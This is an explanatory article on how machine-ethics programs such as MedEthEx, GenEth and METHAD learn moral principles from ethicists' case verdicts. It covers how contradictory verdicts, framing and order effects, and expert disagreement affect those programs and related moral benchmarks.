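# Contradictory expert verdicts and noise in machine ethics case bases

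## How a program learns a moral principle from judged cases

Researchers in machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and moral philosophy, try to build machines whose choices take ethical considerations into account. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 such machines, either built or described in enough detail to build. Some designers start from an ethical theory such as utilitarianism and write it into the program. Others start from particular situations, each with a choice between two actions. They ask an ethicist which action is preferable in each situation, store the answers, and have a program search for a general rule behind them.

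A *case* is a description of a choice between two actions, coded by its ethically relevant features. A *verdict* is a judge's statement of which action is ethically preferable. The *case base* is the stored collection of cases and their verdicts, and the *principle* is the general rule that the program learns from it. Ethicists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, so a case base can contain verdicts that no single principle fits. How a designer handles those verdicts affects which principle the machine follows.

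### Prima facie duties and MedEthEx

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have built several systems that learn from judged cases. They start from the work of the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who thought that morality rests on several basic duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favors, to do good, and not to harm others. Ross called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each one binds unless another duty outweighs it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch remains a real reason to go even when someone has collapsed on the pavement and the right thing is to stay and help.

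Ross thought, for example, that the duty not to harm generally outweighs the duty to do good. But he gave no procedure for weighing duties in a particular case, and left that to intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that people could then rationalize whatever they felt like doing by declaring that the duty on their side was the important one. They proposed trusting intuition only where ethicists agree about a particular case, and having a program work out from those cases how to weigh the duties against each other.

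MedEthEx, their first demonstration, handles a single medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health-care professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The treatment would prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it would improve the patient's life not at all, somewhat or significantly. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases.

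MedEthEx learned its principle from four of the 18 cases. In two of them, the verdict is to accept the patient's refusal. One patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and another refuses a drug that would only relieve the symptoms of a passing virus because he has heard false rumors about its safety. In the other two, the professional should try again to change the patient's mind. A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer, and another man, apparently from depression, refuses simple surgery to remove a growth that has damaged his career and social life. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The program learned to challenge a refusal when it is not fully autonomous and accepting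 it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. This principle also determined the verdicts in the other 14 cases.

The program learns from only four verdicts. According to a calculation from the published figures, if any one of them is reversed and the other three are kept, some principle still fits all four. The program would therefore learn a different principle from a wrong verdict, with no sign of an error.

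How much of the principle changes when a verdict is reversed depends on the case. The part that MedEthEx drew from the religious refusal amounts to "accept any fully autonomous decision", and it also decides eight of the 14 untested cases. If that verdict were reversed, the principle would lose this part, which governs half of the dilemma's cases, though other parts might still give the right answer in some of the eight. Reversing the verdict about the false rumors would have a narrower effect. The principle would then recommend pressing every patient whose refusal is less than fully autonomous and who stands to gain anything from the treatment.

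### Rules from examples

MedEthEx learns by *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, explain it with an example about four people. Alice is happy, and she builds lego for a living and enjoys lego. The other three are not happy. Bob builds lego but does not enjoy it, Claire enjoys lego but works as an estate agent, and Dave is an estate agent who does not enjoy lego. Alice is the positive example, the others are negative examples, and the facts about jobs and hobbies are background knowledge. A program can then find the rule that anyone who builds lego and enjoys lego is happy.

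In the ethical version, the examples are pairs of actions, and the program learns the relation "is ethically preferable to". The technique is attractive here because it can work from a handful of examples, which matters when ethicists must agree on each one, and because it produces a rule that a person can read and dispute. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes three systems in which the Andersons used it to learn this relation: MedEthEx, EthEl (which reminds elderly patients to take medication) and GenEth. Newer work that uses other methods still relies on case-by-case verdicts. The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) takes corrections from a "moral judge", a person or group that names the obligation the agent should have met and the reason for it.

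### How GenEth represents a case

Anderson and Anderson (2014) generalized the method beyond medicine in *GenEth*. GenEth has no built-in list of duties. An ethicist names a dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time, and the program builds its representation from these entries.

The smallest unit is a *feature*, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer gives its degree in an action, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Each feature has a corresponding *duty* to maximize or minimize it, which the program infers from the verdict. If the feature is present in the preferable action, the duty is to maximize it, and if it is present in the other action, the duty is to minimize it. An *action* is represented as a list of integers (a tuple), one for each duty, showing how far the action satisfies or violates that duty.

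A case compares two actions, so GenEth stores it as a tuple of *duty differentials*. Each differential is the preferable action's value for a duty minus the other action's value. It measures how much more the preferable action satisfies that duty, and is negative when the preferable action satisfies it less.

The program also derives a second example from every verdict. If A is preferable to B, then B is not preferable to A, and subtracting in the opposite order flips every sign in the tuple. The original tuple is the *positive case*, and the flipped tuple is the *negative case*.

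A principle, finally, is a set of alternatives, each of which lists a lower bound for every duty differential. With two alternatives and three duties it has this form:

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and Δd₃ ≥ v₃) or (Δd₁ ≥ w₁ and Δd₂ ≥ w₂ and Δd₃ ≥ w₃)

Here Δd₁ is the differential for duty 1, and the v's and w's are the bounds the program must find. One action counts as preferable to another if the pair's differentials meet all the bounds in at least one alternative. The principle then *covers* that pair.

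In GenEth, a principle must be *complete*, meaning that it covers every positive case and so returns every recorded verdict. It must also be *consistent*, meaning that it covers no negative case and so never returns the reverse of a recorded verdict. Inductive logic programming can be less strict. Cropper and Dumančić describe its goal as a rule that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

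### Two driving cases

In the Andersons' worked example of assisted driving, the driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the question is whether the car's automated control should take over. The first two cases involve three duties, which are to maximize prevention of collision, staying in lane, and respect for the driver's autonomy. The tuples below follow that order.

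In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. Taking control has the values (1, -1, -1) and leaving the driver alone has (1, -1, 1), so the two actions differ only in the third value, the driver's autonomy. The verdict is to leave the driver alone. Subtracting the values for taking control from those for leaving the driver alone gives the positive case (0, 0, 2), and reversing the subtraction gives the negative case (0, 0, -2).

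The values run from -1 to 1, so the differentials run from -2 to 2. GenEth begins with the most general principle, (-2, -2, -2), in which every bound is at its minimum. This principle covers both orderings of any two actions, so it treats all actions as equally good. The program then raises the bounds until the principle no longer covers the negative case. Raising the bound on autonomy by one step is enough, so the principle after Case 1 is (-2, -2, -1). Under this principle, an action is preferable if its differential for respect for driver autonomy is at least -1. The other two bounds are still at their minimum and exclude nothing.

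In Case 2, the driver has been weaving in and out of the lane with no object in sight. Taking control has the values (1, 1, -1), leaving the driver alone has (1, -1, 1), and this time the verdict is to take control. The positive case is therefore (0, 2, -2), and the negative case is (0, -2, 2). The principle from Case 1 fails to cover the positive case, where autonomy is -2, and wrongly covers the negative case, where autonomy is 2.

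So GenEth goes back to (-2, -2, -2) and starts raising bounds again. Raising them enough to exclude both negative cases also excludes the positive case from Case 2. The program then adds a second alternative, again with every bound at the minimum, and raises its bounds until it covers that positive case and no negative one. The result is ((-2, -1, -1), (-2, 1, -2)), which means that one action is preferable to another if its differentials for staying in lane and for autonomy are both at least -1, or if its differential for staying in lane is at least 1.

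| Differentials (collision, lane, autonomy) | Where they come from | Principle after Case 1 | Principle after Cases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | Case 1, positive | covers | covers |
| (0, 0, -2) | Case 1, negative | does not cover | does not cover |
| (0, 2, -2) | Case 2, positive | does not cover | covers |
| (0, -2, 2) | Case 2, negative | covers | does not cover |

The new principle is complete and consistent, but it also applies well beyond the two cases it was learned from. The alternative that requires at least 1 for staying in lane still has a bound of -2 on collision, so the principle, read literally, ranks staying in lane above leaving it even when staying makes a collision more likely. No ethicist stated this ranking, although no case has yet ruled it out. The Andersons call such determinations about untested cases provisional and expect further cases to refine the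 principle. Their Case 3, about a driver speeding to a hospital, adds two duties, and by Case 6 the principle has five alternatives, one of which covers any action that does better at preventing a collision.

### One reversed verdict

Suppose a second ethicist disagrees with the verdict in Case 2. The road is empty and nobody is in danger, so she thinks the car should leave the driver alone. She accepts the same features and numbers and disagrees only about which action is preferable. Her verdict therefore adds the positive case (0, -2, 2) and its negative, (0, 2, -2), to the case base.

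Those are the two tuples already recorded for Case 2, with their roles exchanged. The first ethicist's verdict means that a complete principle must cover (0, 2, -2), and the second's means that a consistent principle must not. GenEth therefore cannot find a principle that is both complete and consistent. An alternative covers (0, 2, -2) only if none of its lower bounds is above the corresponding number, and excludes it only if at least one is. Adding more alternatives does not help, since each must also either cover or exclude the tuple. Any rule that uses only these three numbers, with or without lower bounds, gives a single answer for (0, 2, -2), so it cannot match both verdicts.

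A set of verdicts forms a *contradiction* if no principle in the system's language can satisfy all of them. The most obvious kind is a pair of opposite verdicts on the same case, but verdicts on different cases can also contradict each other. A learner that requires both completeness and consistency cannot learn any principle from a case base that contains even one contradiction, however well the remaining verdicts fit together.

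If the second ethicist's verdict replaces the first instead of joining it, the positive cases are (0, 0, 2) and (0, -2, 2). The principle from Case 1, which requires only that autonomy be at least -1, fits them and their mirror images perfectly. GenEth would then have a complete and consistent principle that is simpler than before, under which the car leaves a weaving driver alone. If the first ethicist was right, that principle is wrong, but nothing in the case base shows it. As with the four cases of MedEthEx, a single mistaken verdict goes unnoticed unless another verdict conflicts with it. Even then, the conflict does not show which verdict is mistaken, or whether either is.

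Ross expected conflicts like this. He regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of science, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he thought it a mistake to assume that those convictions are all true or even consistent with each other. He advised giving up a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. A philosopher can take years to do this, but a program that needs a complete and consistent principle cannot produce one until somebody has decided what to do about the conflict.

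Designers can handle contradictory verdicts in five ways. They can admit only cases on which ethicists agree. They can admit verdicts, check them for contradictions, and ask the ethicists to withdraw or revise those that conflict. They can stop requiring a perfect fit and penalize the learner for each verdict its principle violates, which lets it treat some verdicts as noise, meaning errors rather than evidence about what is right. They can keep the contradictory verdicts and reason from them, as a court may have to do with conflicting precedents. Or they can collect verdicts on the same case from several ethicists and combine them into one.

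## Why ethicists' verdicts conflict, and how often

Opposite verdicts in a case base do not show why the judges disagreed. Anderson and Anderson hoped that GenEth would help ethicists find out. They say the program can show which of three differences divides two ethicists: they may see different ethically relevant features in a case, assign different degrees to the same features, or weigh the same features differently. Contradictions can also arise because one ethicist is inconsistent or because someone records a verdict incorrectly. The examples below all concern the driver who weaves in and out of the lane on an empty road.

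| Where the conflict arises | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between ethicists | Different features | One ethicist counts the fright of a passenger in the back seat, and the other considers only the driver and the lane. |
| Between ethicists | Different degrees | Both count the driver's autonomy, but one thinks that taking the wheel for ten seconds hardly infringes it, and the other thinks it a serious intrusion. |
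| Between ethicists | Different weights | Both enter the same numbers, but one cares more about the lane and the other more about autonomy. |
| Within one ethicist | Change of mind | She used to favor leaving the driver alone, but has since read about accidents caused by drowsiness. |
| Within one ethicist | Wording or order | She favors taking control if the question mentions "steadying the car", but not if it mentions "overriding the driver". |
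| Within one ethicist | Near indifference | She finds the two actions almost equally good, and picks one on Monday and the other on Friday. |
| In the record | Miscoding | She says "take control", and the person at the keyboard selects the other action. |

Of the three differences between ethicists, only a difference in weights is certain to produce a contradiction. A difference in degrees can be hidden by the coding. Suppose the first ethicist codes the weaving driver as before, with a loss of autonomy of 2, and favors taking control. Her positive case is (0, 2, -2). The second ethicist thinks the loss of autonomy is twice as large and favors leaving the driver alone, so her positive case is (0, -2, 4). Both verdicts fit the principle that an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane and loses no more than 3 in autonomy, or if it gains at least 3 in autonomy. Under this principle,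 keeping to the lane justifies a moderate loss of autonomy but not a large one. However, the two entries describe the same driver on the same road, so what the car does will depend on whose estimate of the loss it uses. A disagreement about features can be hidden in the same way, because the extra feature makes one case look like two.

Some differences in degree come from disagreements about facts rather than morals. Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability as factors that affect a feature's value, rather than as separate features. Two ethicists with identical moral views could therefore enter different numbers because they disagree about how often weaving drivers crash. Accident statistics, rather than a discussion of the value of autonomy, might settle that conflict.

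Careful coders also disagree. For their survey of machine ethics, Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify 49 papers by the ethical theory behind each system. They discussed their disagreements between rounds but still could not agree on four papers. Classifying papers is different from judging right and wrong, but coding the features of a case requires a similar kind of interpretation.

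The Andersons' diagnosis works partly by elimination. If two ethicists enter the same features and the same degrees but reach opposite verdicts, the Andersons infer that they weigh the features differently. This assumes that each verdict is the ethicist's settled view. The same conflict could also arise if one ethicist was nearly indifferent or had just judged a similar case. Psychologists and philosophers have collected some evidence on how often that happens.

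### How far ethicists disagree with one another

Much of the evidence about experts comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialized in ethics.

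The participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody acts in a way that kills one. In Switch, the person flips a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills someone else. In Push, he pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, he pulls a lever that drops someone through a trapdoor in front of it.

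Afterwards the philosophers answered a question about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a side effect of achieving it. Philosophers often use the doctrine to explain why flipping the switch may be acceptable when pushing the hiker is not. About 60 percent endorsed it. At that rate, two philosophers picked at random would disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the maximum for a yes-or-no question is 50 percent.

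The rate of disagreement depends heavily on who picks the cases, so it may be lower in other case bases. Philosophers write about trolley problems because the answers are contested, whereas the five ethicists who tested GenEth's principles considered more practical dilemmas and were unanimous on 17 of 28 questions.

Verdicts also depend on who is judging. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a study of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Those who called themselves consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, were more likely to endorse harming one person to save several than were deontologists, who give more weight to duties, or virtue ethicists, who start from good character. This disagreement is probably not noise, since each ethicist may be applying her own theory consistently and would then give the same verdict if asked again. A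 project that consults only one ethicist would find no conflict, but its principle might reflect her school of thought.

### What order and wording do to a verdict

Order effects are harder to defend, because an ethicist's verdicts on two cases should not depend on which one she reads first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups and varied the order. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

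Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, described how the order of two cases affects people's verdicts. People who see Push first tend to condemn it, and then condemn flipping the switch as well. Those who see Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch, but do not go on to accept pushing.

The philosophers then seemed to choose a principle to match. Although they had all read the same scenarios by then, 62 percent of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, against 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. The gap widened when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took into account the order of a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck (whether, for example, a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely). Of the philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encourages people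 to treat the cases differently, 70 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent of those who saw both pairs in the opposite order. For people with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

This would be a serious problem for a system like GenEth, but the evidence that order changes principles is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the effect again in their larger 2015 study. In that study, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing Push or Drop first. However, they noted that only 66 of the philosophers had taken part under conditions close to the original experiment's, too few for a proper comparison.

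The order of the cases again affected participants' verdicts about them. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 among those who judged it first and 4.2 among those who judged it second, so order alone moved the average from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. These averages combine philosophers and other academics, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find that the order effect was smaller among philosophers, although the sample was large enough to reveal even a fairly small difference.

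Several things that might have reduced the order effect did not. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among the philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or among the 40 percent who said they had a stable opinion about it before the study. Among the ethics specialists, 26 percent rated the two scenarios equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42 to 52 percent, though the difference between the two groups' shifts could be due to chance.

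GenEth's help system suggests what type of case the ethicist should add next. The program therefore partly determines the order of the cases, and a verdict on a hard case could depend on which case came before it. A designer could test for this by giving a second ethicist the same cases in reverse order.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants in the 2015 study also chose between two programs for responding to a disaster, which in one version was a disease that would kill 800 people. One program would certainly save 200 people. The other had a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved", and others read the same options in terms of how many would "die". For the first disaster they read about, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 79 percent under the "die" wording. Among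 the other academics, 43 and 83 percent did.

Each philosopher read their first disaster in only one of the wordings, so these figures do not show whether any individual would reverse an answer. But the wordings were assigned at random, so the two groups should be much alike. Allowing for sampling error, the gap between them implies that at least 47% of philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

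Differences in wording also create conflict between people. On the same figures, two philosophers picked at random would disagree 33 percent of the time if both read "die", 44 percent if both read "saved", and 60 percent if they read different versions. If a team collects verdicts from several ethicists and lets each of them paraphrase the case, the differences in wording could cause many of the conflicts.

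The two wordings may not mean quite the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. It would then be reasonable to answer differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who credit this suggestion to Mandel, doubt that it explains their results. If it did, the same wording should have had the same effect in the second disaster that each participant read about, but the answers to that one moved closer to an even split. They allow that some other rational explanation may exist.

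*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports slightly more encouraging results. The study tested moral philosophers and lay people on five scenarios, each in two versions meant to push answers in opposite directions. In one scenario, a man on a pier can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman. This change significantly affected lay people but not philosophers. Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups, and the effect was somewhat but not significantly larger for lay people. Taken individually, only the scenario modeled on the disease problem showed a clear framing effect among philosophers.

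Philosophers may resist some kinds of framing, but the evidence is thin. When Schwitzgebel asked about the statistics, Wiegmann acknowledged that the result for the shark scenario would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. Horvath and Wiegmann also think nobody can tell without an experiment in which cases philosophers will do better.

### Asking the same judge again

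These experiments all infer inconsistency within a person from differences between groups. A more direct method is to question the same person twice. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, 1,313 online participants, who were not a sample of ethicists, rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them again. In the first round, 62 percent of the pairs received inconsistent ratings.

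That number needs care because any difference between the two ratings counted as inconsistent. The published averages imply that the ratings in an inconsistent pair differed by about 1.7 points on average, out of a possible 5. Many of those participants must have leaned the same way in both cases, only more strongly in one. GenEth uses judgments about which action is preferable, so a difference in strength alone would not give it opposite verdicts.

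In the second round, participants fully resolved 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs, reduced the gap in others, and left 30 percent unchanged. Some improvement would happen by chance, since a pair that starts far apart has more room to move closer than to move further away. The total inconsistency score is a better guide because it includes the pairs that started out consistent. It fell from 5.16 to 3.16 on a scale that runs to 25, so participants became more consistent overall.

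People resolved more of their inconsistencies when they saw the paired cases together. One group judged the cases one at a time again and fully resolved 38 percent of its inconsistent pairs. A second group saw the two cases of each pair side by side and resolved 52 percent. A third also saw its own earlier answers, with a question about whether they were consistent, and resolved 51 percent. People who admitted an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some admitted one and left it in place, and others removed one without acknowledging it.

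Although trolley problems are artificial, people may answer them about as consistently over time as they answer other moral questions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compares judgments about dilemmas in which one person must be sacrificed with answers to two general questionnaires about morality. All three were about equally stable on three measures.

Repeated judgments can separate conflicts that look identical after a single round. Suppose that one ethicist, whenever she meets the weaving driver, favors taking control with probability p₁, that another does so with probability p₂, and that each answer is independent of the last. If the first ethicist judges the case twice, she contradicts herself with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and the same formula with p₂ applies to the second. The two of them conflict with each other with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting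 the average of their two rates of self-contradiction gives

[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] = (p₁ − p₂)²

Two ethicists who lean the same way to the same extent conflict with each other as often as each contradicts herself. The gap between the two rates grows as their leanings move apart. If both favor taking control 80 percent of the time, they conflict in 32 percent of single rounds, but each also contradicts herself 32 percent of the time, so they have no lasting disagreement. If one favors taking control 95 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, they conflict 86 percent of the time and contradict themselves only 14 percent of the time on average, so the conflict comes mostly from their different leanings. A designer who collects one verdict from each may see the same split in both situations, with one vote for taking control and one for leaving the driver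 alone.

The sequence of an ethicist's answers can also help explain why they conflict. An ethicist who says "leave, leave, take, take, take" has probably changed her mind, and her latest verdict is the one to record. One who says "take, leave, take, take, leave" may be close to indifferent, and neither verdict is much evidence of what is right. If her answers change with the wording or the preceding case, the presentation is affecting them. A single odd answer among many looks more like a slip.

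The method can make an ethicist look more settled than she is, because she may remember her earlier answers and repeat them. It helps to leave some days between rounds and to change the names in the cases and the order in which they appear. It also helps to change the wording, because a description that pushes an ethicist towards one verdict will probably push her the same way every time and make her seem perfectly stable. Miscoding needs a separate check. If the ethicist keeps saying "take control" and the case base records the opposite, somebody has to compare her answers with the stored entry to find the error.

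## Admitting only cases on which ethicists agree

The simplest way to keep contradictory verdicts out of a case base is to leave out the cases that ethicists dispute. Anderson and Anderson follow this policy with GenEth. According to their project website, Machine Ethics, the first step of their method is to find cases with "general agreement" about which action is preferable. They also think a machine should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they extend this limit to whole domains, arguing that it would be unwise to let autonomous systems work in a domain where ethicists cannot reach a consensus.

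This policy rules out opposite verdicts on the same case, but not contradictions between cases. The ethicists might all agree on one verdict for one case and the opposite verdict for another, even though the program codes both cases with the same numbers.

### Why ethicists might agree about machines

The Andersons think ethics looks more divided than it is because people keep discussing the difficult issues and stop discussing the ones they have resolved. In the GenEth paper and in *Toward ensuring ethical behavior from autonomous systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), they also argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

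They offer little evidence for this comparison, but it is plausible for some dilemmas. A nurse at the end of a double shift has her own interests, and ethicists may disagree about how much a patient can ask of her. A robot has few such interests. In the Andersons' scenario about an eldercare robot, its only duty to itself is to keep running, mainly by charging its batteries.

Other dilemmas involve two competing interests of the same person. If a patient refuses his pills, respect for his autonomy conflicts with concern for his health. This conflict is the same whether a nurse or a robot brings the pills, so using a robot gives ethicists no new reason to agree.

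### How many ethicists make a consensus

According to the GenEth paper, a consensus of ethicists determines the verdict in each case. The paper does not report how many ethicists were consulted, how they were consulted or what share had to agree. Its description of the program in use refers to "the ethicist" who identifies the relevant features, and the healthcare paper also describes the system working with "an ethicist". One ethicist served on the project. That person may have chosen cases on which other ethicists seemed sure to agree. If so, the case base contains predictions of a consensus rather than a record of one.

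The Andersons also use the word "consensus" loosely, counting a majority as one when they discuss the test described below. Five people choosing between two actions always produce a majority, so a designer who applied that standard to such a panel would never exclude a case.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. An ethicist and the machine choose between actions in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons do not specify a pass mark.

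The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) matched the system's. The project's own ethicist matched it on all 28 questions. The other four matched it on 25, 25, 24 and 21.

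All five ethicists agreed with the system in 17 dilemmas. In the other 11, at least one disagreed, but a majority never did. The ethicists gave 17 dissenting answers in total, so five of these dilemmas must have had one dissenter and six must have had two.

| Number of dilemmas | Votes for and against the system's answer | Votes without the project's ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–1 |
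| 6 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

The Andersons say that the majority agreement in all 28 dilemmas shows a consensus. But six of those majorities become ties if the project's ethicist is excluded. The match rate falls less, to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 percent.

Of the 28 dilemmas in the test, 17 were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles. Because those principles are complete and consistent, the system could only repeat the recorded verdicts on these cases. The questions about them show whether other ethicists accept the verdicts, and only the 11 new dilemmas show whether the principles work outside the case base.

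In discussing the results, the Andersons do not say how many of the dissenting answers concerned training cases. If any of the 11 split dilemmas was a training case, GenEth learned from a verdict that was not unanimous. If none was, all 11 new dilemmas split the panel, and the four outside ethicists agreed with the system on only 27 of their 44 answers to them. That is 61 percent, compared with 88 percent overall and about 50 percent expected from a coin toss between two actions.

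The Andersons expect better results if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This could clear up misunderstandings, but wording can also push ethicists towards a verdict, as the experiments on framing showed. A higher score would therefore not necessarily mean that the ethicists agreed more about the underlying dilemma.

### What unanimity costs

A strict consensus rule excludes many cases even when the judges mostly agree. Suppose each judge joins the majority 88 percent of the time, independently of the others. Three judges would then all agree on about 68 percent of cases (0.88³), five on 53 percent, ten on 28 percent, and twenty on 8 percent. A larger panel makes a consensus more convincing but leaves fewer cases to learn from.

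The five ethicists in the Andersons' test were unanimous on 61 percent of the 28 dilemmas and split 3–2 on six, whereas independent judges would produce about three such splits. Dissent seems to have concentrated on particular dilemmas, which suggests that some were contested and that the dissent was not just random slips. With only 28 dilemmas, this evidence is weak. Requiring four votes out of five would have kept 22 of them. That rule allows for one slip, but it also overrules a lone ethicist who has thought carefully about the case.

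Agreement can be much lower. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators, whom the paper does not describe as ethicists, judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Each pair agreed on the preferable action in 65 to 69 percent of the dilemmas. If every answer was a choice between two actions, all three agreed on only about half. They agreed far more often about what would be best for the person in the dilemma, and one pair gave the same answer 98 percent of the time. The researchers kept the disputed dilemmas and settled them by majority vote.

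### METHAD's clinical cases

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had a similar policy in mind for METHAD, a program that advises hospital staff on ethical dilemmas. The project page *METHAD*, from the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, describes test cases with "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions".

The published system draws on a wider range of cases. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) rejected court rulings as a source of verdicts because what is legal is not always ethical, and public surveys because a survey cannot capture the detail of a clinical case. They chose cases of the kind that hospital ethics committees decide, taking 69 from published collections. If the source suggested a solution, they recorded it. Otherwise, their institute's ethics team specified what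 ethics committees would most likely decide.

They do not describe any check on whether ethicists agreed about each case, and the 69 cases include some about abortion and some about treatment that seems futile. A committee's decision can also hide disagreement among its members. The case base contains one answer per case, but this does not show a consensus behind each answer.

Meier and colleagues excluded the principle of justice from METHAD because there is no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources fairly. METHAD uses only the other three principles proposed by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence, nonmaleficence and respect for autonomy. The user has to decide, for example, whether a treatment costs too much. Doctors can allow for this more easily than for the exclusion of individual cases, because they can know that METHAD leaves out costs.

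METHAD's recommendations matched the recorded answers in 92 percent of training cases and 75 percent of test cases. Test accuracy was 92 percent for patients' refusals of treatment, 68 percent for cases about pregnancy and the beginning of life, and 60 percent for futile treatment. Meier and colleagues regard a competent patient's refusal as less controversial than many other dilemmas, so METHAD may do worse where ethicists disagree more. But each of these categories had only 8 to 11 cases, and the researchers had added variations in which autonomy was decisive, which may also have raised accuracy on refusals.

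### Moral datasets and split labels

Researchers who test language models on moral questions must also decide whether to include disputed cases. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether models can predict "widespread moral judgments". Its designers left out ambiguous dilemmas and had several crowd workers relabel each example.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) revisits examples from ETHICS and collects reasons as well as labels. Annotators who judge an action wrong also select the principles behind their judgment from a list of ten that includes harm, justice and keeping promises. This separates agreement on the label from agreement on the reasons for it.

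GenEth needs ethicists to agree on both the right action and the ethically relevant features of the case. Suppose two ethicists agree that a car should take control from a weaving driver, one because he is leaving his lane and the other because he might hurt somebody. If the designer codes the case as the first ethicist sees it, GenEth learns that staying in lane can outweigh the driver's autonomy. If the designer follows the second, it learns that preventing harm can outweigh his autonomy. The two principles could then give opposite answers about a driver who strays from his lane where he cannot hurt anyone. The Andersons say that ethicists often agree about the relevant features too, but their test compared only choices of action.

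Some evidence suggests that experts disagree about features. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a benchmark of 50 clinical dilemmas and coded them much as GenEth does. Each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) each of four values. Eight other physicians then recoded the cases, two or three per case. On average, two physicians assigned the same code 59 percent of the time. In 83 percent of their disagreements, they differed on whether an option affected a value at all, rather than on whether it promoted or violated it. The researchers had chosen cases with difficult trade-offs, so physicians might agree more about ordinary ones.

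Recent benchmarks treat disputed material in several ways. For *PrinciplismQA* (2025), two experts reviewed each of about 2,500 multiple-choice questions on medical ethics, which led to 393 revisions and 318 deletions. In the benchmark's open-ended questions, reviewers disagreed about 274 of the 6,692 points that a good answer should include, and a panel of physicians resolved 68 percent of these disagreements through discussion. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) keeps only scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks the moral rule at issue.

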